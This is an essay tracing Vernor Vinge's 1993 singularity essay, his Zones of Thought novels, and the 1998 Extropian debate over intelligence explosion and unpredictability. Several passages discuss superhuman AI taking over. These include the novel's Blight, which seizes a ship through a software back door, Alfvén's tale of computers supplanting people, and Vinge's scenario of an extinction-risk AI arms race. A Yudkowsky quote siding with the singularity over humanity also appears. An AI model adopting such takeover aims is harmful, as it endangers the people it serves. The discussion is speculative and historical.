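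Strong superhumanity threatens the self more directly. Humans exchange thoughts slowly, through speech and writing, but Vinge expected the new minds to communicate at any rate they liked, including much faster ones. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem. There may then be no definite answer to how many people are in a room.

Vinge concluded that the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with narrow connections between them. He thought the future could be seen as a dream of truly knowing one another, but also as a lot like his worst case, presumably because in both, minds something like ours become parts of something larger.

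Some moral ideas would need rebuilding. According to the NASA notes, people at Moravec's workshop asked whether murder would be the same crime if back-up copies of your soul existed. Promises, punishment and property also depend on the same person being around later. But good and evil wouldn't necessarily stop applying. Pain would be as bad for a mind that can merge with others as for one that can't. In either of Vinge's scenarios, whether a human-like component of a larger mind is suffering seems a reasonable moral question, and the answer would help to tell the dream from the nightmare. Vinge thought that some ethics would survive, and mentioned Good's rule and perhaps a way of telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection. His essay ends with a line from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who wrote that mind becomes God when it has "passed beyond the scale of our comprehension".

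### Thirty sources

Nine of the thirty entries in the bibliography are fiction. Of the rest, seven are technical papers and reports, if Searle's philosophical article counts as one, and nine are books by scientists, mostly for general readers. The remaining five are harder to classify: Ulam's tribute to von Neumann, Vinge's own Omni column, Platt's private remark, a personal communication about the Thinking Machines workshop, and an entry for Good's rule that lists no publication. Vinge clearly remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but could not find where Good had stated it, so he asked readers for help. The closest published discussion he could point to was a 1980 article in Analog on getting along with extraterrestrials.

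Vinge mostly uses his scientific and fictional sources for different purposes. Moravec's book supports the hardware trend that the forecast depends on, and Penrose, Searle, Stent and two papers on neurons supply reasons it might fail. Vinge uses fiction to show what the singularity would be like. Greg Bear's "Blood Music" shows the world changing in hours, a Larry Niven story gives the most chilling picture Vinge had seen of a mind that lives too long, and Michael Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers* shows a network awakening as a nightmare. The forecast does not depend on the nine stories, but without them the reader would have much less idea why it mattered. *Dune* is a partial exception, because it is his only example of a ban in the argument for inevitability.

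Some sources belong on both sides. Hannes Alfvén, a Swedish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1970 for his work on electrically conducting fluids, published his tale of the big computer in 1966 under the name Olof Johannesson. It is written as a history from the future of how computers took over from people. Computers were not Alfvén's field, so his scientific reputation is not evidence about whether they will take over, but the book shows that a leading physicist chose fiction to say they would. Drexler's book is nonfiction, but he had noticed that readers of classic science fiction "find it much easier to think about the future", according to an excerpt from one of Brand's books in Centauri Dreams' *Two Ways to Look at the Future* (2006).

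### The Whole Earth reprint

Brand also gave the essay its first large audience. He was guest editor of the Summer 1993 issue of Whole Earth Review, a magazine descended from his catalog, and invited Vinge to write about his current views on the singularity. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject, and later sent a revised version. That version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), ran in the Winter issue with an introduction by Brand. According to the contents page of Whole Earth Review (1993), reviews of Vinge's novels came next, and then "Cautions on the Superhuman Transition" by the neurobiologist William Calvin.

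Brand wrote in his introduction that the idea had haunted him since he first read of it in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. The novel led him to ask for an essay, and he received the one Vinge had written for NASA. He also remarked that he could think of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction, "as well it should".

Most of those references were gone by the time readers saw that remark. For the magazine, Vinge cut the mentions of Herbert, Asimov, Bear, Niven and Swanwick, and the first eleven numbered notes all cite nonfiction. This made the version for a general magazine look more like a scientific paper than the one he had given to engineers, though he may only have been saving space, since he trimmed other passages too.

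The essay spread easily because Vinge allowed anyone to copy the symposium version as long as they kept it whole. Max More also reprinted it. In a list of his nonfiction, Vinge mentioned reports of translations into Belorussian and Punjabi, on what appear to be the websites of a web-hosting guide and a discount-code company. He did not change his mind about the definition. In *The Singularity and Schools*, a post on a blog about the singularity (Socrates, 2012), he says, "I'm still where I was in my 1993 essay".

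## Novels written around the singularity

In the 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that writers of hard science fiction felt a wall across the future. In a note he added in the early 2000s, he described the "bag of tricks" they used to get past it, either by denying that superhuman machines were possible or by keeping them at a safe distance from the plot. He had used several of these tricks himself. The characters of *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) skip over the singularity. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) it has happened many times, but far away, and in *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) it can't happen at all. The first two novels came out before the essay, so he did not write them to illustrate it.

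### The empty Earth

*Marooned in Realtime*, the sequel to *The Peace War*, reuses its bobbles. People now know that time stops inside a bobble, so they can use one to travel into the future, but not back. In the twenty-third century, everyone outside a bobble disappears. People who emerge later find an empty planet, and some agree to keep jumping forward together until enough bobbles have opened to restart the human race. After 50 million years they have gathered about 300 people, according to Publishers Weekly.

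Someone then tampers with the settlement's computers so that one of its leaders, Marta Korolev, stays outside while everyone else makes a jump. She grows old alone on Earth, keeping a diary, and dies before the others emerge. The novelist Jo Walton (2009), in *Murder in deep time*, said the diary was what made the book worth rereading. Wil Brierson, the private policeman from "The Ungoverned", investigates and finds out who left her behind, but nobody learns what happened to the rest of humanity.

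The survivors argue over whether aliens attacked or people changed into something else. One of them, Della Lu, has spent most of 9,000 years exploring the galaxy and found two civilizations that had vanished in a similar way, but no proof of the cause. Vinge was less neutral in his afterword. According to *Put government in a museum* (Varga, 1987), he predicted a singularity and wondered whether alien species had already gone through theirs, which might be why we hear nothing from them. This is one answer to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy so large and old shows no sign of other intelligent life. In the mid-1990s he told Kelly that he had come to give this answer much more weight. In 1998 he wrote that intelligent species destroying themselves would explain the silence better, and in 2009 he told McCauley that he had no idea what the explanation was.

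Vinge does not depict the singularity in the novel, but he shows how quickly people were approaching it through the travelers' equipment, which depends on when each of them left. A reader commenting on Walton's review remembered a couple who spent their life savings on the best technology available before bobbling themselves. They later met a couple who had left a few months after them, as if for a camping trip, with much better supplies from a neighborhood store. The reader warned that he might have the details wrong.

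Fantasy Book Cafe's reviewer found it a little odd to set all of *Marooned in Realtime* after the singularity, when the point of the singularity is that nobody can predict what follows, but noted that removing humanity neatly avoids the problem. Of the three novels, this one also stays closest to Vinge's claim, since the characters know no more about the singularity than the reader does. The drawback is that an alien attack would have left Earth just as empty.

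### A galaxy sorted by intelligence

For *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge wanted humans and superhuman minds in the same story. He used an idea from his 1988 story "The Blabber". Alan Brown (2017), in *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, described the idea as Vinge's solution to a future that would defy description. In the novel, the galaxy is divided into regions called the Zones of Thought, where the laws of physics change with distance from the galactic center and limit how intelligent anything can be.

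The Unthinking Depths, at the center of the galaxy, allow only minimal intelligence. A crew that strayed into them would become too stupid to fly the ship out. Around the Depths lies the Slow Zone, which includes Earth. People think normally there, but no machine can be truly intelligent and nothing can travel faster than light. Farther out, in the Beyond, machines can be as intelligent as people and ships can travel faster than light. Automation that works well at the top of the Beyond degrades as a ship moves inward. The Beyond's many civilizations gossip over a network much like Usenet, the internet discussion system of the time. In the Transcend, the outermost zone, minds can become godlike.

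In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, an interview about a later sequel, Vinge said that the Zones make the singularity spatial instead of temporal, with each Zone a different stage. This solves a storytelling problem by letting characters from different stages meet, which they couldn't do if the stages were separated by time. *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* (2024) quotes a character who compares the lower Zones to the deep ocean. The superior beings at the surface cannot effectively reach down, though they fish and sometimes poison the upper levels. Useful things that only they could make also drift down.

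When a civilization in the Beyond passes through its singularity, it becomes a Power and moves to the Transcend, where its activities mean nothing to those it left behind. Vinge told Gizmodo that some inhabitants of the Transcend resemble superintelligent plants. In his paraphrase, one Power won't help the humans against a dangerous neighbor because it is like a homeowner who knows that the man next door is poisoning the plants but does not want a shooting match. The essay's comparison with how people treat animals suits this Power well, although the Power explains itself far more clearly than a being beyond human understanding should be able to.

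In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge suggested that people might not recognize a superhuman creation as intelligent and might take it for a force of nature. His example was the Zones in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, regions of space where physics works differently. The characters do not know whether the Zones are natural or somebody made them. If somebody did, the greatest mind in the novel never appears in it, and the Zones are the only sign that it exists.

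Vinge admitted to Gizmodo that the Zones rest on a magical assumption, adding, "I think in reality we're all in the Slow Zone." He can't have meant this entirely literally, since superhuman machines are impossible in the Slow Zone and he still expected them on Earth. Presumably he meant that there is no region with more permissive physics for us to travel to.

### The Blight

The plot begins when human researchers from the Beyond open a laboratory at the lower edge of the Transcend to study an ancient archive. They wake the Blight, a Power that had been dormant for five billion years and takes over other minds, natural and artificial. The researchers try to escape in two ships, but only the one carrying children in cold sleep gets away. In his piece *A Fire Upon The Deep*, the computer scientist John Regehr quotes the passage in which the other is lost.

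The crew know that any communication will let the Blight in, so they have shut down most of the ship's sensors. The Blight plays a laser over the hull until it finds a sensor on the faster-than-light drive, which the ship's computer must read for the jump to succeed. The signal reaches a back door that the Blight had planted in the software, and the Blight takes control with milliseconds to spare. It tries to cancel the jump, but the mechanism has already started, and the ship is doomed.

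Readers can follow the scene because a patient human intruder could have planned each step. The Blight just carries the steps out faster, which is what Vinge would soon call weak superhumanity. He had written Mr. Slippery's powers in "True Names" in much the same way. Regehr thought Vinge's vision of computer security would be a more fitting legacy than the singularity, which he said plays no role in the novel. One of his readers objected that the Powers are post-singularity beings. That is true of the setting, but any fast, hostile intruder would have worked in this scene.

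The danger in the novel is an old evil that careless people dig up, whereas the superhuman minds in the essay are dangerous without anyone being evil. Walton, in Reactor's *All right, one quest. But never another!* (2011), noted that the story opens with the metaphor of a mummy's tomb and called it a fight of good against evil. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, read the Blight as authoritarianism in its elemental form, which fits the libertarian reading of Vinge's work. A commenter on Walton's review, who had nearly assigned the book to his class on science fiction and politics, complained that Vinge's collectivist villains are all alike.

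Vinge told Gizmodo that the Blight was "a bottom feeder", one of the few superhuman beings that tried to make a living at the boundary with the lower Zones. On this account, we can understand the villain because it is inferior to other superhuman beings. That is consistent with the rest of his universe, but it means that the one superhuman mind whose aims drive the plot has the aims of a human conqueror.

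The ending departs further from the essay. The heroes reach the Countermeasure, a device that extends the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light-years. It destroys the Blight, wrecks thousands of civilizations that depended on the physics of the Beyond, and kills trillions. Walton called this a transcendent victory, and one of her readers called it a pyrrhic one. The heroes stop a superhuman mind by making such minds impossible where it lives. In the essay, Vinge thought that nobody could prevent or confine such minds, and engineers on Earth cannot change the laws of physics to stop them.

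### Persons made of several animals

The refugees land on a planet of doglike animals that the humans call Tines. A single Tine is about as clever as a dog or a rat, but four or more together make one person, with one name and one character. Vinge explained in Publishers Weekly's *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011) that the members of a pack share their thoughts by ultrasound. Packs that come too close garble each other's thinking, so they have to keep their distance.

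When a member of a Tines pack dies, the pack may take in a new one and become a somewhat different person. Vinge compared the difficulties of this to human problems over sex and family. He also enjoyed how worn-out phrases such as "I'm of two minds" took on new meaning when applied to packs, and told Gizmodo that the Tines were a way to look at self-awareness and mortality.

The Tines resemble the strongly superhuman minds in the essay, which could merge and divide. They also fit its suggestion that bandwidth might be what separates self from others. A pack is one person because its members exchange thoughts quickly, and it is separate from other packs because it communicates with them slowly, through speech.

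"The Blabber", where the Tines first appear, came out five years before the essay, and in it Vinge first worked out the idea of a group mind in public. He might have got the idea from computer networks, which he was teaching at the time, or from Minsky's picture of the mind as a society.

Vinge could only assert in the essay that selves of this kind would be strange, but he could make them ordinary in the novel because the Tines have medieval technology and worry about war, succession and old age. They share one alien feature of a superhuman mind but are no cleverer than the reader. The packs show only part of what he feared, because they are small and limited by the reach of sound, whereas the minds in the essay could keep growing.

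### The era of failed dreams

*A Deepness in the Sky* takes place thousands of years before *A Fire Upon the Deep* and entirely in the Slow Zone. None of the characters know that Zones exist, so they take the limits on their technology for laws of nature. They have starships that reach a good fraction of the speed of light, cold sleep for the journeys and excellent medicine, but their technology will never get much better. They count artificial intelligence and faster-than-light travel among the Failed Dreams. In 1998 Vinge explained that in his Slow Zone stories technical progress levels off in a few hundred years, and humankind looks back at our time as the "era of failed dreams".

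In the essay, he had described such a future, in which hardware performance levels off and nothing ever wakes up. In a talk to programmers, Vinge (2005) listed the novel under a scenario called "Legacy Software Forever". One sign of it would be a rule he called "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the best possible performance of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware. Twenty doublings would make a computer about a million times as powerful but raise software performance by only twenty equal steps. Research in physics and materials would eventually stall for lack of better software, and the hardware would stop improving too. Vinge presented all this only as a possibility.

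Programmers in such a world would choose between writing something again and searching for existing code. The novel's programmer-archaeologists search thousands of years of old code for a piece that solves the problem at hand. In *A Finite Future* (2011), Walton wrote that she laughed at the job title because her husband answers most technical questions by looking for a script somebody else has already written.

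The 1993 essay describes a future without the singularity as a golden age. In *A Deepness in the Sky*, where that future has lasted for thousands of years, it looks worse. Civilizations collapse and have to rebuild, and traders moving slowly between the stars help them when they can. Vinge told Prometheus that this was about as good as things could get if hardware stopped improving, and that one of his heroes, Pham Nuwen, kept running into that limit. Readers of the earlier *A Fire Upon the Deep* know that the limit applies only in part of the galaxy. At the end Pham sets off to look for something better, but he heads for the center of the galaxy, away from the regions where more advanced technology is possible.

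### Focus

Without intelligent machines, the characters need people to do the jobs that such machines would do. The Emergents, a tyranny that ambushes the traders, have turned an epidemic brain disease into a tool that makes specialists care only about their subjects. Victims of this process, which the Emergents call Focus, work obsessively and without complaint on whatever their owners assign. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes it as slavery through "a kind of induced autism".

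Focused translators learn the language of the Spiders, the intelligent species on the planet below. The chapters that portray the Spiders as charmingly human turn out to be one translator's work. When the Spiders learn about the Focused, they understandably mistake them for artificial intelligences in revolt.

The Focused closely resemble the human-level minds in the essay, which have a one-sided "dedication" to a task. In the novel they are kidnapped scholars whose friends want them back, so the reader knows what each of them has lost, while the essay describes such minds only in the abstract. But the novel also has someone to blame for their condition. In the essay these minds exist because they are useful, which doesn't require a tyrant.

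Vinge partly restored the point about usefulness through Pham, who dreams of an interstellar empire that would not collapse. Focus could hold it together, and he is tempted, but he gives up the dream because the harm would be too great. The novel is more hopeful about competition than the essay, where Vinge thought that somebody would always take the advantage. However, Pham's refusal is a novelist's choice and doesn't show that real competitors would refuse.

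*Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* finds the premise behind Focus less plausible now that language models exist, since the Emergents reject machines as too rigid and uncreative for the work. It also likens the Focused, whom the Emergents have trouble controlling, to language models, which it describes as similarly obsessive and strangely human. Real-time machine translation, impossible in the Slow Zone, is now ordinary. This counts against the novel as a forecast, though Vinge thought the singularity was more likely than the future it depicts.

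### Thought experiments and adventure stories

In his 1998 replies, Vinge said that his conjectures were inconsistent with one another, which was natural for scenarios, and that with the Zones he had tried to give himself "a playing field" where he could play with the different possibilities. At most one of these scenarios can come true on Earth, but in his galaxy a world where progress has stopped can exist at the same time as a civilization about to become a Power, and a ship can carry someone from one toward the other.

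Vinge decides for each Zone whether superhuman minds are possible, which is the main question on Earth. He told McCauley that the Zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible". The novels can't show whether progress will stop, but they can show what people might do in either case. They can also show whether a strange kind of person, such as a pack, still makes sense when the author has to work out its family life and its wars.

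Regehr reads science fiction partly to learn to think about alternative futures, and considered Vinge one of the best modern writers at following an idea through to its consequences. Smith thought *A Deepness in the Sky* was more about the slowdown in technological progress since the 1970s than about the singularity. Smith saw the Spiders, who hibernate whenever their sun goes dark, as a metaphor for a pause in progress before it resumes.

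Other critics focused on the adventure. Letson (2011), in *Russell Letson reviews Vernor Vinge*, divided *A Fire Upon the Deep* into elements of space opera, planetary romance, alien encounter and intrigue. Amy Harlib, reviewing both Zones novels for Strange Horizons, praised their suspense as well as their ideas. Publishers Weekly judged *Marooned in Realtime* a "bust" as a mystery because most of its characters were stick figures, and preferred Vinge's sidelights.

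Walton loved the books but thought the singularity itself "completely kooky". In *A Finite Future* she compared Vinge's belief in it to the rules of a verse form, which lead a poet to lines he would not otherwise have found. Vinge had to find a way around the singularity before he could write about people in spaceships, so he invented the Zones. If she is right, the novels owe a great deal to the idea, whether or not it is true.

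Some of Vinge's more committed readers also distinguished his fiction from his ideas about the singularity. On the Extropians' email list in November 1996, one member said he preferred the Vinge who wrote *A Fire Upon the Deep* to the one who speculated about the singularity. Twirlip of Greymist (1996, a pseudonym) replied in *Zones of Thought* that Vinge had done most of his thinking on the subject before the novel, and that every Power in it was a civilization that had been through a singularity.

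## The 1998 debate between Vinge and the Extropians

By 1998 the Extropians had been arguing about the singularity on their email list for years. Robin Hanson, an economist on a health policy fellowship at Berkeley, thought such arguments wandered too much to test anything. He decided to hold a debate on Vinge's version of the idea alone and to ask for criticism of it.

In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) told the mailing list that he had invited 34 people to write comments of up to 1,500 words. The invitees he named included I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, Freeman Dyson, Gunther Stent and Eric Drexler, most of whom Vinge had drawn on for his 1993 essay. None of these six sent a comment. Thirteen people did, including Hanson, who had listed himself among the invitees. Three of the thirteen wrote science fiction (Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick),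 Michael Nielsen was a quantum physicist, and most of the others, such as Max More, were Extropians or moved in their circle. Vinge answered all thirteen, and from 6 to 20 September anybody on the mailing list could join in.

### What the word covered

Nick Bostrom, a young Swedish philosopher who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*, agreed with much of what Vinge had said but thought the term "the singularity" needed a clearer definition. He wrote that people used it for at least three things, which he called verticality (technology starts to develop extremely fast), superintelligence (somebody creates superhuman AI) and unpredictability (a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics). Vinge seemed to believe in all three. But if superhuman machines arrived and progress sped up sharply, and people had foreseen the results quite well,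 it would be unclear whether a singularity had happened. Bostrom admitted that this was a question about words, but he thought people would misunderstand one another until somebody settled it.

Broderick passed on a list by Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, who had sorted the meanings differently. The "Transcension" is a change into something more than human and unknowable. The "Inflexion Point" is the moment when progress begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most Extropians were hoping for. The "Wall", or prediction horizon, is the date after which things get too weird to follow. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because it overwhelms people. Discussions of it tend to stop once someone says that nobody can predict anything, much as a religious discussion may stop at the will of God.

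Vinge reduced his claim to two sentences. He wrote that superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past." He did not mention speed in either sentence. He told Bostrom that verticality was only a plausible side effect, and told Broderick that the Wall was part of what he had wanted to convey.

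Vinge also agreed with Peter McCluskey, who complained that the mathematical sound of "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies. Vinge thought the name's greatest weakness was probably its suggestion that something goes to infinity. McCluskey proposed "the transcendence" or "the transcension" as a replacement. Vinge liked "the transcendence", apart from its religious associations, though it is very close to Sandberg's name for the version he trusted least.

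Other people on the list preferred "horizon", since a horizon recedes as you walk toward it. Vinge granted that someone who became more than human would see the change that way. He kept "singularity" because he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and because "horizon" implies that the same person arrives at the far side. He compared the change to a fertilized egg growing into a child, which is hardly described by saying that somebody has enhanced the egg.

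This had little effect on the publicity. When Extropy Online announced the finished discussion, it still asked whether development would "reach an infinite speed around 2030".

### Would smarter machines speed up progress?

Hanson reduced Vinge's vision to two claims and doubted both. The first was that smarter entities produce even smarter ones faster, and the second was that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

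To examine the claim about speed, he described an engineer who keeps redesigning itself to be 1 percent smarter. Suppose that greater ability shortens the work in proportion and that the first redesign takes a month. If later redesigns are no harder than the first, each one takes about 1 percent less time than the one before, and the total never exceeds 101 months, however many there are:

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + 1/1.01³ + … = 101

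The engineer's intelligence would therefore become infinite in less than eight and a half years. This assumes that the redesigns get no harder, and if they do, the same arithmetic gives a very different future.

| Each redesign is harder than the last by | Ability first doubles in | It doubles again in | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51 months | 25 months | infinite by month 101 |
| 0.5% | 59 months | 42 months | infinite by month 202 |
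| 1% | 70 months | 70 months | steady growth of 1% a month |
| 2% | 100 months | 200 months | growth keeps slowing |

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so in the upper two rows something must eventually make the work harder. That is only limited reassurance, because in the top row the engineer is already a thousand times as able as it was at the start when there are still three days left before its ability would become infinite.

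Hanson argued that real improvement looks like the lower rows, because people make the easiest gains first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so students gain less from further schooling. Factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average IQ scores rose a great deal in the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Engineers had better and better computers, but chips kept improving at the same pace because, he wrote, "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

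The chip example is better than the IQ example because it includes the loop that Good and Vinge described. The people who did better on IQ tests were mostly not working on ways to raise IQ, but engineers use each generation of chips to design the next. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, pointed this out on the list and noted that the result had been exponential growth and no explosion. Economists have since found that by the 2010s, doubling the density of a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The work had become harder fast enough to offset both the better tools and the extra people.

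Hanson's other argument came from the economics of growth. If a faster or smarter mind shortens some calculations, certain goods become cheaper once, and world output jumps once. For example, if the economy grows 3 percent a year and better thinking raises output by 10 percent, the economy grows 3 percent again the following year, from a higher level. This is right for one improvement, but Vinge was talking about a series in which each improvement helps to produce the next. Whether the improvements come closer together depends on how quickly they get harder to find, so both of Hanson's arguments depend on that unknown rate.

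Vinge still based his case for rapid progress on his essay's analogy with natural selection, in which faster testing of ideas brings faster progress. Hanson, writing as a participant rather than as editor, took this to mean that progress speeds up with processor speed, which history seemed to contradict. Progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed. Over the last century, processors had become enormously faster without much change in the rate of progress.

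Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that Vinge probably did not mean anything so simple. Machines could run larger and more detailed simulations as well as faster ones, Finney said, and in 1998 they might still do too little of the world's thinking to matter. If their power kept growing, they would do most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that output might then double every two years, and that he wasn't sure this was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind. Doubling every two years means growth of about 41 percent a year, some ten times the usual rate, so even the skeptic's scenario was an upheaval. Hanson said Vinge differed from everybody else on timing. Most thoughtful people, he said, would grant that such changes might happen over a billion years, while Vinge expected them within a few years.

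Hanson didn't discuss the table's second row, where the work gets harder but ability still grows at a runaway pace. Eleven years later, Sandberg (2009), by then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the mathematical models of the singularity and found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. He added that growth would probably be extremely rapid if "mental capital" could be copied, as an AI or a simulated brain could. A human engineer takes decades to raise and train, but copying a machine engineer would multiply the researchers along with their tools, which nothing in the history of chips had allowed.

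### More's surge

Max More was sure that human-level AI would come, but he saw no reason why superhuman AI had to follow quickly. In Vinge's experience, audiences balked at the first claim and then readily accepted the second. More argued that a human-level machine that ran faster would still have a limited imagination and would still have to wait for experiments. Cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not managed to make anybody smarter, so he saw no reason to expect more from machines of the same ability.

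One answer is that they would be working on something easier to change. A programmer can edit software, run the old and new versions overnight and keep the better one, which nobody can do with a colleague's brain. More's point still holds if, as he thought, the obstacle is a lack of good ideas about intelligence, because faster and easier testing would then help only somewhat.

He was even more doubtful that the world would change within weeks of the first superhuman mind, writing, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." That mind would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and slower machines, he argued, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize themselves around the machines. In More's view, computer scientists were more likely than economists to expect the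 world to be transformed overnight.

Sandberg's own comment addressed a related worry, that one group might get superhuman technology first and leave everyone else behind. He thought this unlikely because new technologies were spreading faster than old ones had. Swedes had called the mobile phone a yuppie's teddy bear in the 1980s, but by 1998 a sizable share of the population owned one. He also argued that advanced projects need specialists from so many fields that a small group could not get far ahead in all of them. Even the first country with nuclear weapons had not been able to stop others from building them.

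Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but he told More that a slow one "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one." His reply to Sandberg explains why. He imagined two states with military programs to build superhuman intelligence, each convinced that whoever finished first would win for good. Each spies on the other with better and better tools until the race is down to its last few hours, and both sides take very large risks. "That might be a real extinction event," he wrote. In 1993 he had used competition to argue that nobody could prevent the singularity, and here he presented it as a reason people might not survive one.

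### Mark Twain and the goldfish

In 1997 Vinge had explained his claim about unpredictability to Natasha Vita-More with a comparison that More later reprinted. If Mark Twain were brought forward to 1997, Vinge said, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two and he would love it, but a goldfish would stay "permanently clueless". He thought progress so far had left us in Twain's position, and that after the singularity we would be in the goldfish's.

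Bostrom objected that if we can know nothing about the world after the singularity, we cannot know which present actions would make it better, so trying to steer would be pointless. He called the claim that we can know nothing a mental block, and he made some predictions of his own. He expected superintelligent beings to spread into space in every direction at a good fraction of the speed of light. If several of them competed, he thought economics could help us predict some of their behavior. Most importantly, he argued that their creators would choose their values, and that a being with very advanced technology would remake its surroundings to suit its values. To predict the future in outline, we might therefore only need to know what the people who build the first superintelligence will want.

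He thought it plausible that a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, but found it hard to see why anybody would build one. He assumed that a machine would have unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake. Minsky had written in his afterword to "True Names" that the slightest accident of design would be enough to cause this. If Minsky was right, knowing what the builders want is much less help in predicting what they will get, and much of the unpredictability returns.

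Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison between a goldfish trying to understand us and humans trying to understand superhuman minds. He argued that a goldfish fails because it cannot think abstractly at all, which is different from merely being less intelligent. Humans have general language, which lets them describe more or less anything, so he thought that with enough knowledge about minds in general, they should be able to grasp the general nature of minds greater than their own. Groups of people already understand things that no single member does. Vinge thought a wall blocked our view of the future, but Hanson expected the view to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual."

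Sullivan went further. He thought that because a person with enough time and paper can follow any procedure that a computer can, no superhuman mind could do anything that a broad-minded person could not understand, "given time and data." But by that standard, a plan that would take a person ten thousand years to read is understandable, even though it would still come as a complete surprise.

Finney pointed out that even insects cope with us fairly well at their own level. A butterfly's instincts treat a human as a large animal to avoid, and since some humans carry nets, this is a decent prediction. We might likewise get a few simple things right about posthumans. But a butterfly's instincts don't cover pesticides, which have killed far more insects than nets have.

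Nielsen noted that people can still make useful predictions about an uncertain future. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain of the result, but anyone who followed the polls could give Bill Clinton a very high chance of winning. Nielsen suggested working out what even a superhuman mind could not do. In 1982 physicists had proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. There may be more such limits that nobody has derived yet. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had shown some clear goals to be out of reach. He recalled having claimed, or having had a character claim, that after the singularity people could attain any goal they could state and objectively measure.

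Vinge admitted to Hanson that he had no "killer argument". His intuition still favored the strong claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he now defended only the milder claim that progress in their world would be less understandable than progress had been in ours. He also found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. People are conscious of only a small part of what goes on in their minds, and the same might be true of a superhuman mind. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's but receive the results of an immensely larger organization underneath. Such a mind would seem like a human being with extraordinarily good intuition.

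He attached to his replies an essay, written for a British science fiction convention in 1996, that described a posthuman world in some detail. Many people fear that such a world would be evolution at its bloodiest, with humans as the losers. Vinge thought bacteria were a better model than animals. They compete, but they also swap genes across what we call species, so the losers' solutions survive. Corporations are similar, because when one fails, few people die and others use its knowledge. He imagined superhuman minds forming very large selves to work on a hard problem, then breaking up into smaller ones, perhaps of only human size. He called this one "possible flavor of unknowability", acknowledging the joke with "[sic :-]".

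### Inner needs

Brin, a novelist who had trained as a physicist, put the singularity in a long line of hopes that people could rise above the human condition. For most of history they expected to do it through prayer, good conduct or mental discipline. Later generations put their faith in knowledge and technique. Brin's examples were Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter, space colonies and, most recently, the belief that encrypting every message would bring complete freedom, which some Extropians held.

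This history is a reason for suspicion, but it can't show that the idea is false, since things people hope for can happen. Brin believed that a singularity was very likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that humanity would have to become wiser or destroy itself. That is a reason to want a singularity, but expecting one for that reason is the same habit of thought he had just described.

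Alexander Chislenko warned that people get most excited about whatever quantity is about to peak. He said they had plotted population and then energy use, and both had slowed down. They turned next to expansion into space, but dropped it for computer memory and speed before it could slow down too. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge agreed about the tendency, but thought computing deserved its special place because, unlike energy and rockets, it has a plausible connection to the creation of superhuman minds.

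In his answer to Brin, Vinge said he suspected that he was drawn to the subject by a wish to see logic and technology arrive at answers that met "some kind of inner needs". He thought any thinker who denied having such a bias was deceiving himself. This suggests a motive older than either his science or his fiction. Five years later, he could not tell Blaschke which of those two had influenced him more.

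The comment that moved Vinge most came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then eighteen, who later became known for warning about the dangers of superhuman AI. But in 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity was inevitable and good, and that he would side with it over humanity if he had to choose. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" and took this as a reason to be careful. He noted that Yudkowsky's combination of "Good Thing" and "Inevitable" had driven many of the most successful ideologies whether or not their claims were true, though he added that sometimes the claims are true.

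### "O.K. Uncle"

Hanson did not get the examination of Vinge's claims that he wanted. On 11 September he explained that he had hoped Vinge would flesh out and defend them. Failing that, he would settle for general agreement that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. He had asked about Vinge's concept in particular to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people." Yudkowsky replied that Vinge was busy and that a defense by somebody else counted too. But earlier that day Yudkowsky had conceded that Vinge's idea, while correct, was too abstract to check for flaws.

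Five days later Vinge sent the list his two-sentence definition again, with a ranking of the ways the singularity might or might not happen. He said that his definition did not specify the posthuman environment, and that he welcomed speculation about it. Half an hour later Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." To Hanson, Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Hanson said that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen, and how fast things would move afterward, were not part of the concept, and that Vinge was not willing to elaborate on or defend them.

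This criticism is fair to Vinge's definition. Nobody can measure "less understandable", and Vinge had removed speed, the part that economists could dispute. It is less fair to the 1993 essay, which gave dates and said that the decisive changes might take days or months. Vinge also answered thirteen critics and changed his position on several points, which is more than many authors do. He did not provide the quantitative argument Hanson was asking for, and probably did not have one.

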